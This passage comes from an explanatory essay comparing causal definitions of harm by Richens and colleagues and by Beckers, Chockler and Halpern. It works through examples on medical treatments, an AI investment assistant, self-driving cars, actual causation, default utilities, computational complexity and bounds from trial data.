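Here *h* is the harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 0 is indifferent to harm, and one with a negative λ would give up utility to cause it. An agent with a positive λ requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. One unit makes up for the lost utility, and the other λ units offset the penalty.

With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and no treatment scores 0.5. Treatment 1 scores higher than treatment 2 for any positive λ, which matches the doctors' preference.

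The value of λ matters if treatment 1 is unavailable. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Leaving everyone untreated would then be preferable to treatment 2, which they consider contrary to medical practice. A doctor who cares only about minimising harm would indeed treat nobody, but one who maximises *V* also counts the lives saved. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so she leaves the patients untreated only if λ is greater than 3. Since treatment 2 saves four patients for each one it kills, she would then be requiring more than four lives saved for each life taken. Some doctors may well require that, and the definition of harm doesn't determine whether they are right.

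### The investment assistant

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show that harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Alice has invested $80, and her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply the investment by any factor *K* up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever the market pays, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

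An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses *K* = 20, which gives Alice $2,000 on average. But if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

Portfolio theory usually deals with this by subtracting a penalty of β times the variance, which measures how widely the returns spread. The clever trade then scores 110 − 10,000β and cancelling scores 80. The best choice of *K* scores 1/(4β), as long as that *K* is below the limit of 20. The assistant therefore does best by enlarging the investment if β is less than 0.003125, and by cancelling if β is greater. It never makes the clever trade, even though the trade would leave Alice $10 better off whatever the market did.

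The penalty counts the market's fluctuations against the assistant, even though the trade doesn't change them. Cancelling removes the fluctuations, but Alice then loses anything the market would have paid her above $80. The expected harm from cancelling is about $51.

A harm-averse assistant counts as harm only the losses that its own action adds. The clever trade causes no harm. Enlarging the investment harms Alice when the return is negative, and each unit added to *K* raises the expected return by $100 and the expected harm by $8.33. The assistant therefore chooses *K* = 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and the clever trade if λ is higher, and it never cancels.

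The example is a good argument against using variance as a stand-in for harm, but a weaker one for letting a harm-averse assistant manage anyone's savings. Even with λ = 10, which sounds cautious, the assistant multiplies the investment by 20, and Alice has about a 16 per cent chance of a negative return. This is partly because the example values each dollar equally, however many she has already lost. Richens and colleagues accept that a harm-averse agent can still handle risk badly.

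### The aripiprazole study

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They took a statistical model from an earlier meta-analysis of randomised trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. They set the default action as a dose of zero and measured utility as the improvement in symptoms.

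The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose with 0.2 per cent less effect than the maximum halved the expected harm, and one with 2 per cent less reduced it by 90 per cent.

Lowering the dose by a few milligrams from the peak takes little benefit from the typical patient, because the average effect hardly changes there. It also reduces harm. In the model, patients' responses vary more as the dose rises, so more patients end up worse off than they would have been without the drug.

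These percentages are relative, and the absolute amounts are small. The formula and parameters in the paper's appendix give an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Moving the dose by 2 mg took a λ of 100, which is many times the value needed to rule out treatment 2 in the earlier example. The utility function also leaves out side effects, which many patients would count among the drug's main harms. The study is best read as showing that the calculation can be done with an ordinary dose-response model, and that doses with nearly the same effect can differ greatly in harm.

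### Can a simpler objective avoid harm?

Calculating the harm penalty requires a causal model, which most machine learning systems don't use. They maximise the average of a score *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*), which depends on the action, the context and the outcome that actually occurred. Richens and colleagues call this a factual objective, because one can estimate its average from records of actions and outcomes.

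A well-chosen score can sometimes have the same effect as the harm penalty. A hospital could steer an algorithm away from treatment 2 by scoring a death after treatment 2 lower than a death after treatment 1. Feedback from doctors and patients might produce such a score without anyone planning it. Theorems 2 to 4 concern whether the score would still work if the environment changed.

An action is *strictly harmful* if its harm is needless, meaning that some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if a policy that maximises it there may take a strictly harmful action.

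By Theorem 2, the harm-penalised objective is never strictly harmful for any λ above zero. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because if another action had at least as much utility and less harm, it would have a higher *V* and the agent would have chosen it.

Theorems 3 and 4 assume that the person cares about outcomes to some extent. Specifically, for any two of the actions in question, the best outcome of one must be better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. A patient fails this condition only if she cares so much about which action is taken that, for example, she would rather die treated than survive untreated. Under this assumption, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the person's own utility function a strictly harmful objective (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 extends this result to every factual objective if the assumption holds for the default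 action and two others.

The two treatments illustrate the proof of Theorem 4. Suppose the hospital's score favours treatment 1, and the biology then changes. Of 100 patients, treatment 1 now saves the 50 who would have died untreated but kills 20 of the 50 robust patients, who would have lived. Treatment 2 works as before.

| | Survival before and after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
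| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All the survival rates are the same as before, so the average of any score based on actions and outcomes is also the same. The algorithm therefore still chooses treatment 1, which is now strictly harmful. Retraining does not help, because the new records look like the old ones. No fixed score can give the right answer in both environments, because it favours the same treatment in each, and a score that favoured treatment 2 would have been wrong before the change.

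Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with factual objectives may look safe in training but "are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. The theorems establish only that a harmful shift exists, and the proofs construct one. They do not give the probability that such a shift will occur in a real hospital, or a minimum for the harm it would do. The change in the table had to alter which patients treatment 1 killed without changing the total. A less precise change would usually alter the survival rates as well, and then an algorithm could learn something from the new records.

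Theorem 3 concerns only ties in expected utility. The definition of strict harm requires an alternative that is at least as good, so an action that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has exactly the same expected utility. If treatment 2 saved one more patient in a thousand than treatment 1, it would no longer count as strictly harmful, although it would still kill a tenth of patients who would otherwise have lived.

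Theorem 4 has a trivial exception. An objective that gives a point for the default action and nothing for any other will never select a strictly harmful action, because no action is harmful compared with itself. The proof avoids this case by restricting the actions from which the agent may choose, and the theorem holds only with that restriction. The exception does not help ordinary machine learning, since an agent that never departs from the default would be of little use.

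The comparison between Theorems 2 and 4 also favours the harm-averse agent, because Theorem 2 assumes that this agent has the correct causal model of the new environment, whereas an agent with a factual objective has only the new data. If the harm-averse agent had to learn its model from survival rates alone, it could not detect the change in the table either. The theorems do show that outcome statistics lack the information needed to avoid harm, so no way of scoring outcomes can supply it.

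### Thieves and merciful shooters

The calculation so far includes everything that would have followed from the default action, which brings back the preemption problem. In a version that Richens and colleagues use, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. If the default is that Alice leaves Bob alone, Bob still loses his clubs, so the formula gives a harm of zero.

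Their solution is path-specific harm, which lets the modeller restrict which causal paths count. It uses the same formula but a different counterfactual. The modeller switches the action to the default and passes the change along the chosen paths only. Along every other path, variables respond as if the agent had still taken the original action. In the golf club case, the modeller blocks the path from Alice's action to Eve's. Eve then does nothing, as she did in fact, and Bob keeps his clubs. If having the clubs has a utility of 1 and losing them has a utility of 0, Alice's direct harm is 1.

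The choice of paths is harder to make in cases where an action prevents something worse. Richens and colleagues compare two.

In the theft example, Bob has $2 and two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following him. Alice sees Eve first and steals $1. Eve would have stolen both dollars, but she cannot rob Bob once someone else has.

In the shooting example, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve and has no clear shot at her, but she can see Bob. Alice shoots Bob, and he dies painlessly.

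Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, who raised the problem of preventing worse, hold that the shooter did not. Yet both cases have the same causal model. Eve's presence prompts Alice to act, Alice's act prevents Eve's, and Bob ends up with the middle one of three outcomes. If the outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in both cases, the calculation gives the same results for each:

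| | Alice's act | Eve's act | Bob's utility | Harm by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | 1 | |
| Default, with Eve free to react | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Default, with Eve's act held at "no" | No | No | 2 | 1 |

In both cases, the total harm is zero and the direct harm is 1. Always using total harm would imply that the thief did Bob no harm, while always using direct harm would imply that the merciful shooter harmed him. Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. They justify using total harm for the shooting on the grounds that Alice fired to spare Bob from what Eve would otherwise do.

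In their earlier paper, Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because the definition has no rule for choosing the paths. Anyone who can choose them after seeing the case can usually get the verdict they wanted. Beckers and colleagues ask for a more principled method.

Richens and colleagues reply that direct and total harm answer different questions. In both cases Alice did something to Bob that was harmful in itself, which is direct harm, but she didn't leave him worse off overall than if she had done nothing, so there was no total harm. On their view, "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone says which kind of harm they mean. They compare this with a clinical trial in which the patients who receive a placebo also receive extra nursing care. A researcher may want to know how much better the treated patients did overall, or how well the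 drug itself worked once she allows for the extra care. Nobody thinks the definition of a treatment effect is faulty because it leaves that choice to her.

This reply is fair for measurement, since a researcher can publish both figures, but it is less satisfactory when someone needs one verdict, as in the case of the self-driving car that steered Bob into the safety fence. Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the injuries from the fence and 0 for a collision with the stationary vehicle. If the default is for the car to do nothing, its total harm to Bob is zero. If the modeller blocks the path by which hitting the fence prevented the collision, the direct harm is 0.5. The first figure favours the manufacturer in a dispute, and the second favours Bob. The second figure is also rather strange, because it depends on a world in which the car drives straight on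 and somehow does not hit the vehicle in front of it. In the theft, Eve could at least have brought about the corresponding world by leaving Bob alone.

The reply also leaves open how an agent should act on the two figures. Richens and colleagues suggest giving each path its own λ, so that an agent could be very averse to doing harm directly and less averse to harm that comes through other people's actions. But with any such weights, the agent must treat the theft and the shooting alike. In both cases, acting gives Bob a utility of 1 and a direct harm of 1, while the default gives him a utility of 0 and no harm. If λ for direct harm is below 1, Alice should rob Bob in the one case and shoot him in the other. If it is above 1, she should do neither and leave him to Eve.

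## How is harm calculated against a default level of welfare?

Beckers and colleagues define harm by comparing the outcome with a default utility, a level below which an outcome can count as harm, regardless of which action would have reached that level. Their definition doesn't require a default action or a choice of causal paths. To determine whether an act caused the shortfall, they use Halpern's existing definition of actual cause. In an expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, they also measure the size of a harm and add up harms across people.

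### Actual causes

The but-for test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Halpern's definition keeps the test but lets us hold some variables at their actual values.

Let *X* be the act, which may consist of one variable or several. Its actual value is *x*, and *x*′ is an alternative. Let *O* be the outcome, with actual value *o*, and let *o*′ be a different outcome. Then *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ is an actual cause of *O* = *o* rather than *O* = *o*′ if three conditions hold:

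- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set *W* of other variables, with actual values *w*, such that setting *X* to *x*′ while keeping *W* at *w* would have led to *o*′. In symbols, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] *O* = *o*′.
- **AC3.** *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2 by itself.

If *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of causes. If a match sets fire to a barn while a dog barks, the match and the barking together satisfy AC2, but the match does so alone, so the pair is not a cause. But if two fires merge and burn down a house, the house would still burn if either fire were removed and would survive only if both were, so the two fires together are the cause and each fire is part of that cause.

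In the heart-attack case, let *H* be 1 if Batman has a heart attack and *C* be 1 if the cannonball hits him. *S* is 1 if the heart attack kills him, *K* is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and *D* is 1 if he dies. The equations are

*S* = *H*

*K* = ¬*S* ∧ *C*

*D* = *S* ∨ *K*

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The cannonball can kill Batman only if the heart attack has not already done so.

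| | *H* | *S* | *K* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, keeping *K* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Batman dies with or without the heart attack, so the heart attack is not a but-for cause of his death. But he was already dead when the cannonball hit him, so the cannonball killed nobody, and AC2 allows us to keep *K* at 0. With *K* at 0, Batman survives if he has no heart attack, so the heart attack is an actual cause of his death.

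This result requires a model that uses *K* to represent the fact that the heart attack killed Batman first. In a simpler model with *D* = *H* ∨ *C*, we could only hold *C* at 1, because the cannonball did hit him. Neither event alone would then be a cause, as with the merging fires.

Beckers and colleagues find the same pattern in a military case. A drone tries to protect a refugee camp by bombing the nearby rebels who are about to kill the refugees. It mistakes the refugee camp for the rebel base, and its bombs kill the refugees. They would have died anyway, but the drone still caused their deaths, since the rebels' attack never killed them.

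### The conditions for harm

To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues add a utility function *u* and a default utility *d* to the causal model. An act *X* = *x* harms a person if some alternative *x*′ and some outcome *o*′ satisfy two conditions:

- **H1.** The actual outcome is below the default: *u*(*o*) < *d*.
- **H2.** *X* = *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′, and *o*′ would have been better for the person: *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

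The act *strictly* harms the person if the same alternative also satisfies a third:

- **H3.** *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*″), where *o*″ is the outcome that *x*′ would have produced with no other variables held fixed.

If Batman's utility is 1 when he is alive and 0 when he is dead, and the default is 1, then his death is below the default. The heart attack caused his death. H3 also holds, because he would have been no worse off without the heart attack. The heart attack therefore strictly harms him.

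Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs caused Robin to go without them, and Robin would have been happier with them, so H2 holds. But if the default is the utility of having no clubs, Robin's utility is not below it, so H1 does not hold and Batman has not harmed him, only failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting the default and expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

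H2 closely follows Bontly's contrastive definition. A case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg shows why it would be too broad to say simply that an act harms someone if it causes any outcome below the default. In it, Barney has a painful disease. Pills A and B together would cure him, pill A alone would partly cure him, and nothing works without pill A. He wrongly believes that pill A works best alone, so he takes A on Monday and skips B on Tuesday.

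If the default is full health, taking pill A caused an outcome below the default. But without pill A the patient would not have improved at all, whether or not he took pill B. No contrasting outcome is better than the actual one, so H2 fails and taking pill A did not harm him. Skipping pill B did harm him, because taking it would have completed the cure.

H2 also allows any option in the model to serve as the contrast. In another of their cases, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Under H2, the Joker harmed Batman because he could have left him alone. Knight likewise harmed Phil by choking him, whatever Knight would otherwise have done.

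### The car and the fence

The case of the self-driving car shows what H3 adds. Let *C* be 1 if there is a stationary vehicle ahead. Let *F* be 1 if the system steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. *FH* is 1 if the car hits the fence, and *CH* is 1 if it hits the vehicle. The equations are

*F* = *C*

*FH* = *F*

*CH* = *C* ∧ ¬*FH*

As before, Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

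| | *F* | *FH* | *CH* | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| System does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| System does nothing, keeping *CH* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the default is that Bob is unhurt. His utility of 0.5 is below the default, and holding *CH* at its actual value of 0 gives a contrasting outcome that is better for him, so steering into the fence harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would in fact have led to the collision. The manufacturer can therefore accept that its car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified. Beckers and colleagues point out that whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them.

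In Bob's model, *F* has a third value, 2, which represents alerting him. If he is right that he could have swerved around the vehicle, *F* = 2 leads to a utility of 1 with no variables held fixed. H3 is then satisfied, and the car strictly harmed him.

This disagreement is partly factual, since a warning might have come too late for Bob to avoid the collision, and partly about which options belong in the model. In the example, the manufacturer had restricted the system to doing nothing or hitting the fence. If only programmed options count, a manufacturer can avoid a finding of strict harm by programming fewer of them, which would be a poor rule for liability. Beckers and colleagues claim only to identify what the two sides disagree about, not to resolve the dispute.

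A rescue example illustrates a similar point. Veronica pulls Betty from a fast river and breaks Betty's arm in the process. If the only alternative was letting Betty drown, Veronica did not harm her. If a gentler rescue was possible, the answer depends on the default. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is being saved unhurt, but not if it is drowning.

### Measuring the harm

When the act caused *o* rather than *o*′, the amount of harm relative to that contrast is

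harm = max{0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)}

The total harm of the act is the largest value among all contrasts that satisfy the causal conditions, or zero if none do. The "min" sets the comparison point at the lower of the default and the contrast outcome.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the formula with a restaurant bill of $100. A tip of *t* dollars gives the waiter a utility of *t*/100, and the default is the customary 20 per cent, or 0.2. Alice has only $5, the restaurant takes tips only in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves $1, the best contrast is a tip of $5, so the harm is

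min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04

If she tips all $5 she has, she causes no harm, even though the waiter gets less than the default. If she had $30, a $1 tip would cause a harm of 0.19, and a tip of $20 or more would cause none. Someone who wanted to maximise the waiter's utility would leave the full $30.

When the outcome is uncertain, one can average the harm over the possible contexts. Suppose a medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery cures 90 per cent of patients, whose utility is then 1, and kills the other 10 per cent, whose utility is 0. Surgery has the higher expected utility, 0.9 compared with 0.5.

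With a default of 1, the medication's expected harm is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because surgery would have cured nine patients in ten. The expected harm of surgery is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because the medication would have kept the tenth patient stable. Beckers and colleagues' figures work out at 0.5 and 0.1, which do not follow from their formula but also rank surgery as less harmful. If the patient has become used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm while surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05, so minimising harm now favours the medication.

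They regard this as a sensible refusal to gamble when a good enough outcome is certain. But under their rule, medication would still count as less harmful than surgery if surgery killed one patient in a million and cured everyone else, because improvements above the default do not reduce harm. Their objection to Richens and colleagues, that a doctor who only minimises harm may withhold a good treatment, therefore applies to their own rule.

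### Small risks and large groups

Expected harm can also conflict with how people treat small risks. Beckers and colleagues assume that a trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and that driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves that chance. A quick trip has a utility of 1, a slow trip 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 for driving at the limit and about 0.1 for driving slowly. Yet most people drive at the limit, and most would want a driverless car to do the same even after hearing these figures.

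To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues replace each probability with a weight:

weighted expected harm = Σ *w*(probability of context) × harm in that context

If *w* gives a chance of one in two million a weight of zero, driving at the limit has a weighted harm of zero and becomes the less harmful choice. Other people give small risks too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that this caused a significant net increase in deaths.

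Weights that match people's reactions may therefore be bad guides to policy. The weights also depend on how finely the modeller divides the contexts. If *w* rounds very small probabilities down to zero, splitting one dangerous context into many rarer ones can remove the whole risk from the calculation.

Beckers and colleagues use weighting to answer a puzzle from Norcross. Many people judge that one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches, that the headaches are worse than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that exposing them to that risk is worse than one death. These judgements form a circle. But in Norcross's stories, the risk comes from driving to buy headache medicine in one case and from poisonous gas in the other. People may ignore the familiar risk and exaggerate the strange one. If so, their judgements are not circular, because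 they weight the two risks differently.

About five people would die in either story, so a policymaker would need a reason to treat the two stories differently. Beckers and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may reasonably accept higher risks from activities that are part of normal life.

A different problem arises when a policy concentrates harm on a few people. Harming one person for certain has the same expected harm as giving each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of that harm, but people find it more troubling to single out a victim. Giving extra weight to small probabilities makes this problem worse, because the *n* small risks then add up to more than the one certain harm.

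Beckers and colleagues therefore sketch a separate penalty for unfairness. The modeller lists in advance the groups that a policy should not burden disproportionately. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than β, the total harm increases by α.

Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, and β is 0.5. If the victims are all the residents of a listed neighbourhood, the average harm is 1 in the neighbourhood and 0.01 in the whole population, so the total is 1,000 + α. If a lottery chooses the victims, everyone has an expected harm of 0.01, and the total stays at 1,000. The list of groups can include every group of five people or fewer, which would protect a single victim. But for any fixed α, enough headaches would still outweigh one death plus the penalty.

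The default can also protect individuals. In one example, five patients will die without transplants, and killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, would provide the organs. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that Billy and the patients continue in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. The conclusion about the patients follows only if the patients' default is to die of their illnesses. If it is to stay alive in their present condition, their deaths fall below the default and the transplants would have prevented them, so leaving Billy alone would harm all five.

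Harm and benefit can have different defaults. Guests at a child's birthday may be expected to bring a present worth between $15 and $20. A cheaper present counts as a harm, a more expensive one as a benefit, and anything within the range as neither. Beckers and colleagues therefore replace the default *d* with an interval from *d*<sub>h</sub> to *d*<sub>b</sub>. In Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, the gain in utility equals benefit minus harm, but with an interval this is not always true. An $18 present leaves the child better off than no present, yet it counts as neither a benefit nor a harm.

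### Sixteen per cent or none

For the treatments in the previous section, Richens and colleagues found that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients. Beckers and colleagues, who take the default to be the utility of a cured patient, get 16 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 2.

Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients. Half of those it kills would otherwise have died of the disease, but the treatment killed them first, just as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could. The treatment is therefore an actual cause of all these deaths.

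Treatment 1 leaves 20 per cent of patients to die of the disease. Treatment 2 would have cured 80 per cent of those patients, so for them the choice of treatment 1 rather than treatment 2 is a but-for cause of death:

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The remaining 4 per cent would have died with either treatment or with none. Beckers and colleagues find nothing they could hold fixed that would have let these patients survive, so they do not count them as harmed.

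By the same reasoning, treating nobody harms 46 per cent of patients. Half would die, and 92 per cent of those would have been saved by at least one of the treatments. This avoids the conclusion that a doctor harms no one by withholding treatment from everyone.

The figure of 16 per cent depends on whether treatment 2 would eliminate the disease in patients who are fatally allergic to it. Suppose it eliminates the disease in everyone but causes a fatal allergic reaction in a fifth of patients. All patients would live or die as before. A patient in the remaining 4 per cent received treatment 1 and died without an allergic reaction. AC2 lets us hold the absence of a reaction fixed and switch her to treatment 2, which eliminates the disease, so she survives. Treatment 1 therefore harms her too, which raises its total to 20 per cent, the same as for treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues do not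 write out the causal model for this example, but their figure is correct only if the disease would still kill such a patient who took treatment 2 and had no reaction.

Richens and colleagues object to comparing each patient's outcome with the best available alternative. Medical researchers usually measure a drug's harms against a control group. If treatment 1 works less well than treatment 2 for some patients, they would call it less effective for those patients, not harmful. Under the best-alternative definition, treatment 1 harms nobody until someone develops treatment 2, and then it harms 16 per cent of those who take it, even though its effects haven't changed. Richens and colleagues accept that the comparison may suit a doctor who can tell which treatment each patient needs. But a doctor who can't tell has no reason to regret prescribing treatment 1, since treatment 2 offers the same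 chance of survival.

Beckers and colleagues object to default actions because, if the default is the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend, a doctor who follows the guidelines never does harm, even when a patient has a rare reaction far worse than the illness. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a baseline and need not be the right thing to do. They say one should measure the harm of the reaction by comparing the treatment with no treatment.

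They add that default utilities create a similar gap, because nobody at or above the default counts as harmed. If a thief steals half of someone's lottery winnings, the victim may still be rich, so the default must rise to the level of the full jackpot for the theft to count. In another of their cases, Bob has $1, Alice steals *K* dollars from him through his credit card, and Eve gives him *K* dollars out of pity, so he ends up with the $1 he started with. For the formula to give a harm of *K*, the default must be at least 1 + *K*, so it would have to increase with the amount stolen. One could instead measure Bob's utility before Eve's gift, but someone would then have to decide when to measure.

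### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues also argue that the definition counts some harmless choices as harms. A soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer has a duty to rescue him if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier dead.

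Let *R* be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue. *S*₁ is 1 if the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue attempt fires, *S*₂ is 1 if the other sharpshooter fires, and *D* is 1 if the soldier dies.

*S*₁ = *R*

*S*₂ = ¬*R*

*D* = ¬(*R* ∧ ¬*S*₁ ∧ ¬*S*₂)

The soldier dies whatever the officer does. But *S*₁ was actually 0, and if we hold it there and set *R* to 1, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier survives. The officer's decision is therefore an actual cause of the death. The default must also be above the utility of death, since otherwise even the man who shot the soldier would not have harmed him. So the officer harmed the soldier. H3 does not change this, because a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off. Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for an act to be harmful, but not sufficient.

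The objection is hard to answer because the heart-attack case has almost the same structure. In both, someone dies, the alternative would have set off a backup cause of death, and the person survives only if we hold the backup at "no". To count the heart attack as a harm but not the officer's inaction, one must appeal to something outside the equations, such as the difference between doing something and allowing it.

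Beckers and colleagues accept a similar result in an example of their own. Someone must choose which of two children will live, and would be equally distressed by either death. If she saves child 1, we can hold that child's survival fixed and switch her choice to child 2, and then both survive. Her actual choice therefore strictly harms her, although no choice would have saved both.

Richens and colleagues avoid the result about the officer because the total harm of his decision is zero. But the total harm of the heart attack is also zero if we ignore the pain. To count it as a harm, they would have to block the path to the cannonball, and that requires judging which paths matter.

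A version of the golf-club case raises a different problem, which is that Alice can count as harming Bob as much as someone who robs him. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her clubs and keeps them. Unknown to her, Eve is planning to rob Bob and would not dare to if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. Suppose Bob's utility is 0 if he is robbed, 0.5 if he is neither robbed nor given clubs, and 1 if he has clubs and avoids the robbery. For Eve to have harmed him, the default must be above 0. If it is 0.5, Eve's harm to Bob is 0.5. If Alice had given him the clubs, his utility would have been 1, so her harm to him is also min(0.5, 1) − 0 = 0.5.

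This objection arises because the same default applies to everyone who affects Bob. It does not depend on holding any variables fixed, since Alice's decision is a but-for cause of the robbery. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the context, but Alice and Eve act in the same context. Richens and colleagues use default actions, so they can compare what Alice does with keeping her clubs and what Eve does with leaving Bob alone.

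A default utility has the advantage of distinguishing the thief from the merciful shooter, whose cases have identical causal models and utilities. If Bob's default in the marketplace is keeping both his dollars, the thief harmed him. If his default as Eve's captive is death by torture, the shooter did not harm him, because a painless death is better than that default. But whoever sets these defaults has already made the judgement that separates the cases. Beckers and colleagues criticised path-specific harm for giving the modeller too much freedom, and Richens and colleagues fairly reply that the modeller must also supply a default utility. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) similarly holds that there is often no single correct notion of harm and that the choice of pathways and baselines may be normative.

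### The cost of the calculation

Applying the definition can require a very long search, because finding a contrast that satisfies AC2 may mean trying each alternative act with every possible set of variables held fixed. Ten other variables form 1,024 sets, and thirty form more than a billion.

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act did harm is DP-complete. A problem in the class DP has two parts. The first is to determine whether something exists that is easy to check once found, such as an alternative and a set of variables that satisfy AC2. The second is to determine that nothing of a certain kind exists, such as a smaller cause, which AC3 rules out. DP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and the time needed to solve them is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

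The proof turns questions about causation into questions about harm. For any event in a causal model, it adds an outcome with a utility of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, and sets the default at 1. An act then harms the person exactly when it causes the event, so any method for deciding harm would also decide causation, a problem Halpern had already shown to be DP-complete.

To calculate the amount of harm, one lists the possible amounts in order, checks whether the harm is at least as large as the middle one, discards the half this rules out, and repeats. Each step may involve another hard search, but a thousand possible amounts require only about ten steps.

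Richens and colleagues argue that this rules out most uses in machine learning, which often involve many variables and continuous ranges of actions and outcomes. Even their own simple model of aripiprazole has a continuous range of doses. Beckers and colleagues reply that many useful models are small, that large policy problems often have symmetries that shorten the search, and that the but-for test, which only requires trying the alternative acts, is often enough.

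The aripiprazole model is weak evidence that calculating harm is intractable, because it has no variables between the dose and the outcome to hold fixed. One could compare the actual dose with a fine grid of others. Calculating harm in a model of a hospital or a road network would be much harder. Using only the but-for test would make the calculation manageable, but would give up the part of the definition that deals with preemption.

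*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) later simplifies the causal account in this way. It cites Beckers and colleagues as its example of a causal account and defines a "causal harm gap" for an AI agent. The measure takes cases in which a baseline decision led to a harmless outcome and uses the agent's internal model to estimate the outcome of a different decision in the same cases. Because it includes a baseline decision and holds no intermediate variables fixed, it is closer in practice to the calculation that Richens and colleagues proposed.

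## Can these harms be measured from data?

Both definitions of harm depend on how a patient would have fared under a different choice, which nobody can observe. Richens and colleagues could calculate the harm of the two treatments because they assumed that the patients' traits were independent. Without such an assumption, a hospital has only its data. Even a randomised trial cannot show who was harmed, because no patient is in both the treated and the untreated group.

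### Bounds from a trial

Suppose a very large trial finds that 80 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated patients survive. Let *a* be the share of patients who would survive either way, *b* the share who would survive only with treatment, *h* the share who would survive only without it, and *n* the share who would die either way. If the default is no treatment and only survival matters, *h* is the share whom the treatment harms. The trial establishes that

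*a* + *b* = 0.8

*a* + *h* = 0.5

*a* + *b* + *h* + *n* = 1

These three equations don't determine four unknowns. They do give the other shares in terms of *h*: *a* = 0.5 − *h*, *b* = 0.3 + *h* and *n* = 0.2 − *h*. No share can be negative, so *h* is between 0 and 0.2. Any value in that range fits the trial perfectly, as these three examples show for 100 patients:

| | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.2 |
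|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Survive only with treatment | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Survive only without treatment | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The first column describes treatment 1 and the second describes treatment 2. In general, if *p*₁ is the survival rate with treatment and *p*₀ the rate without it,

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

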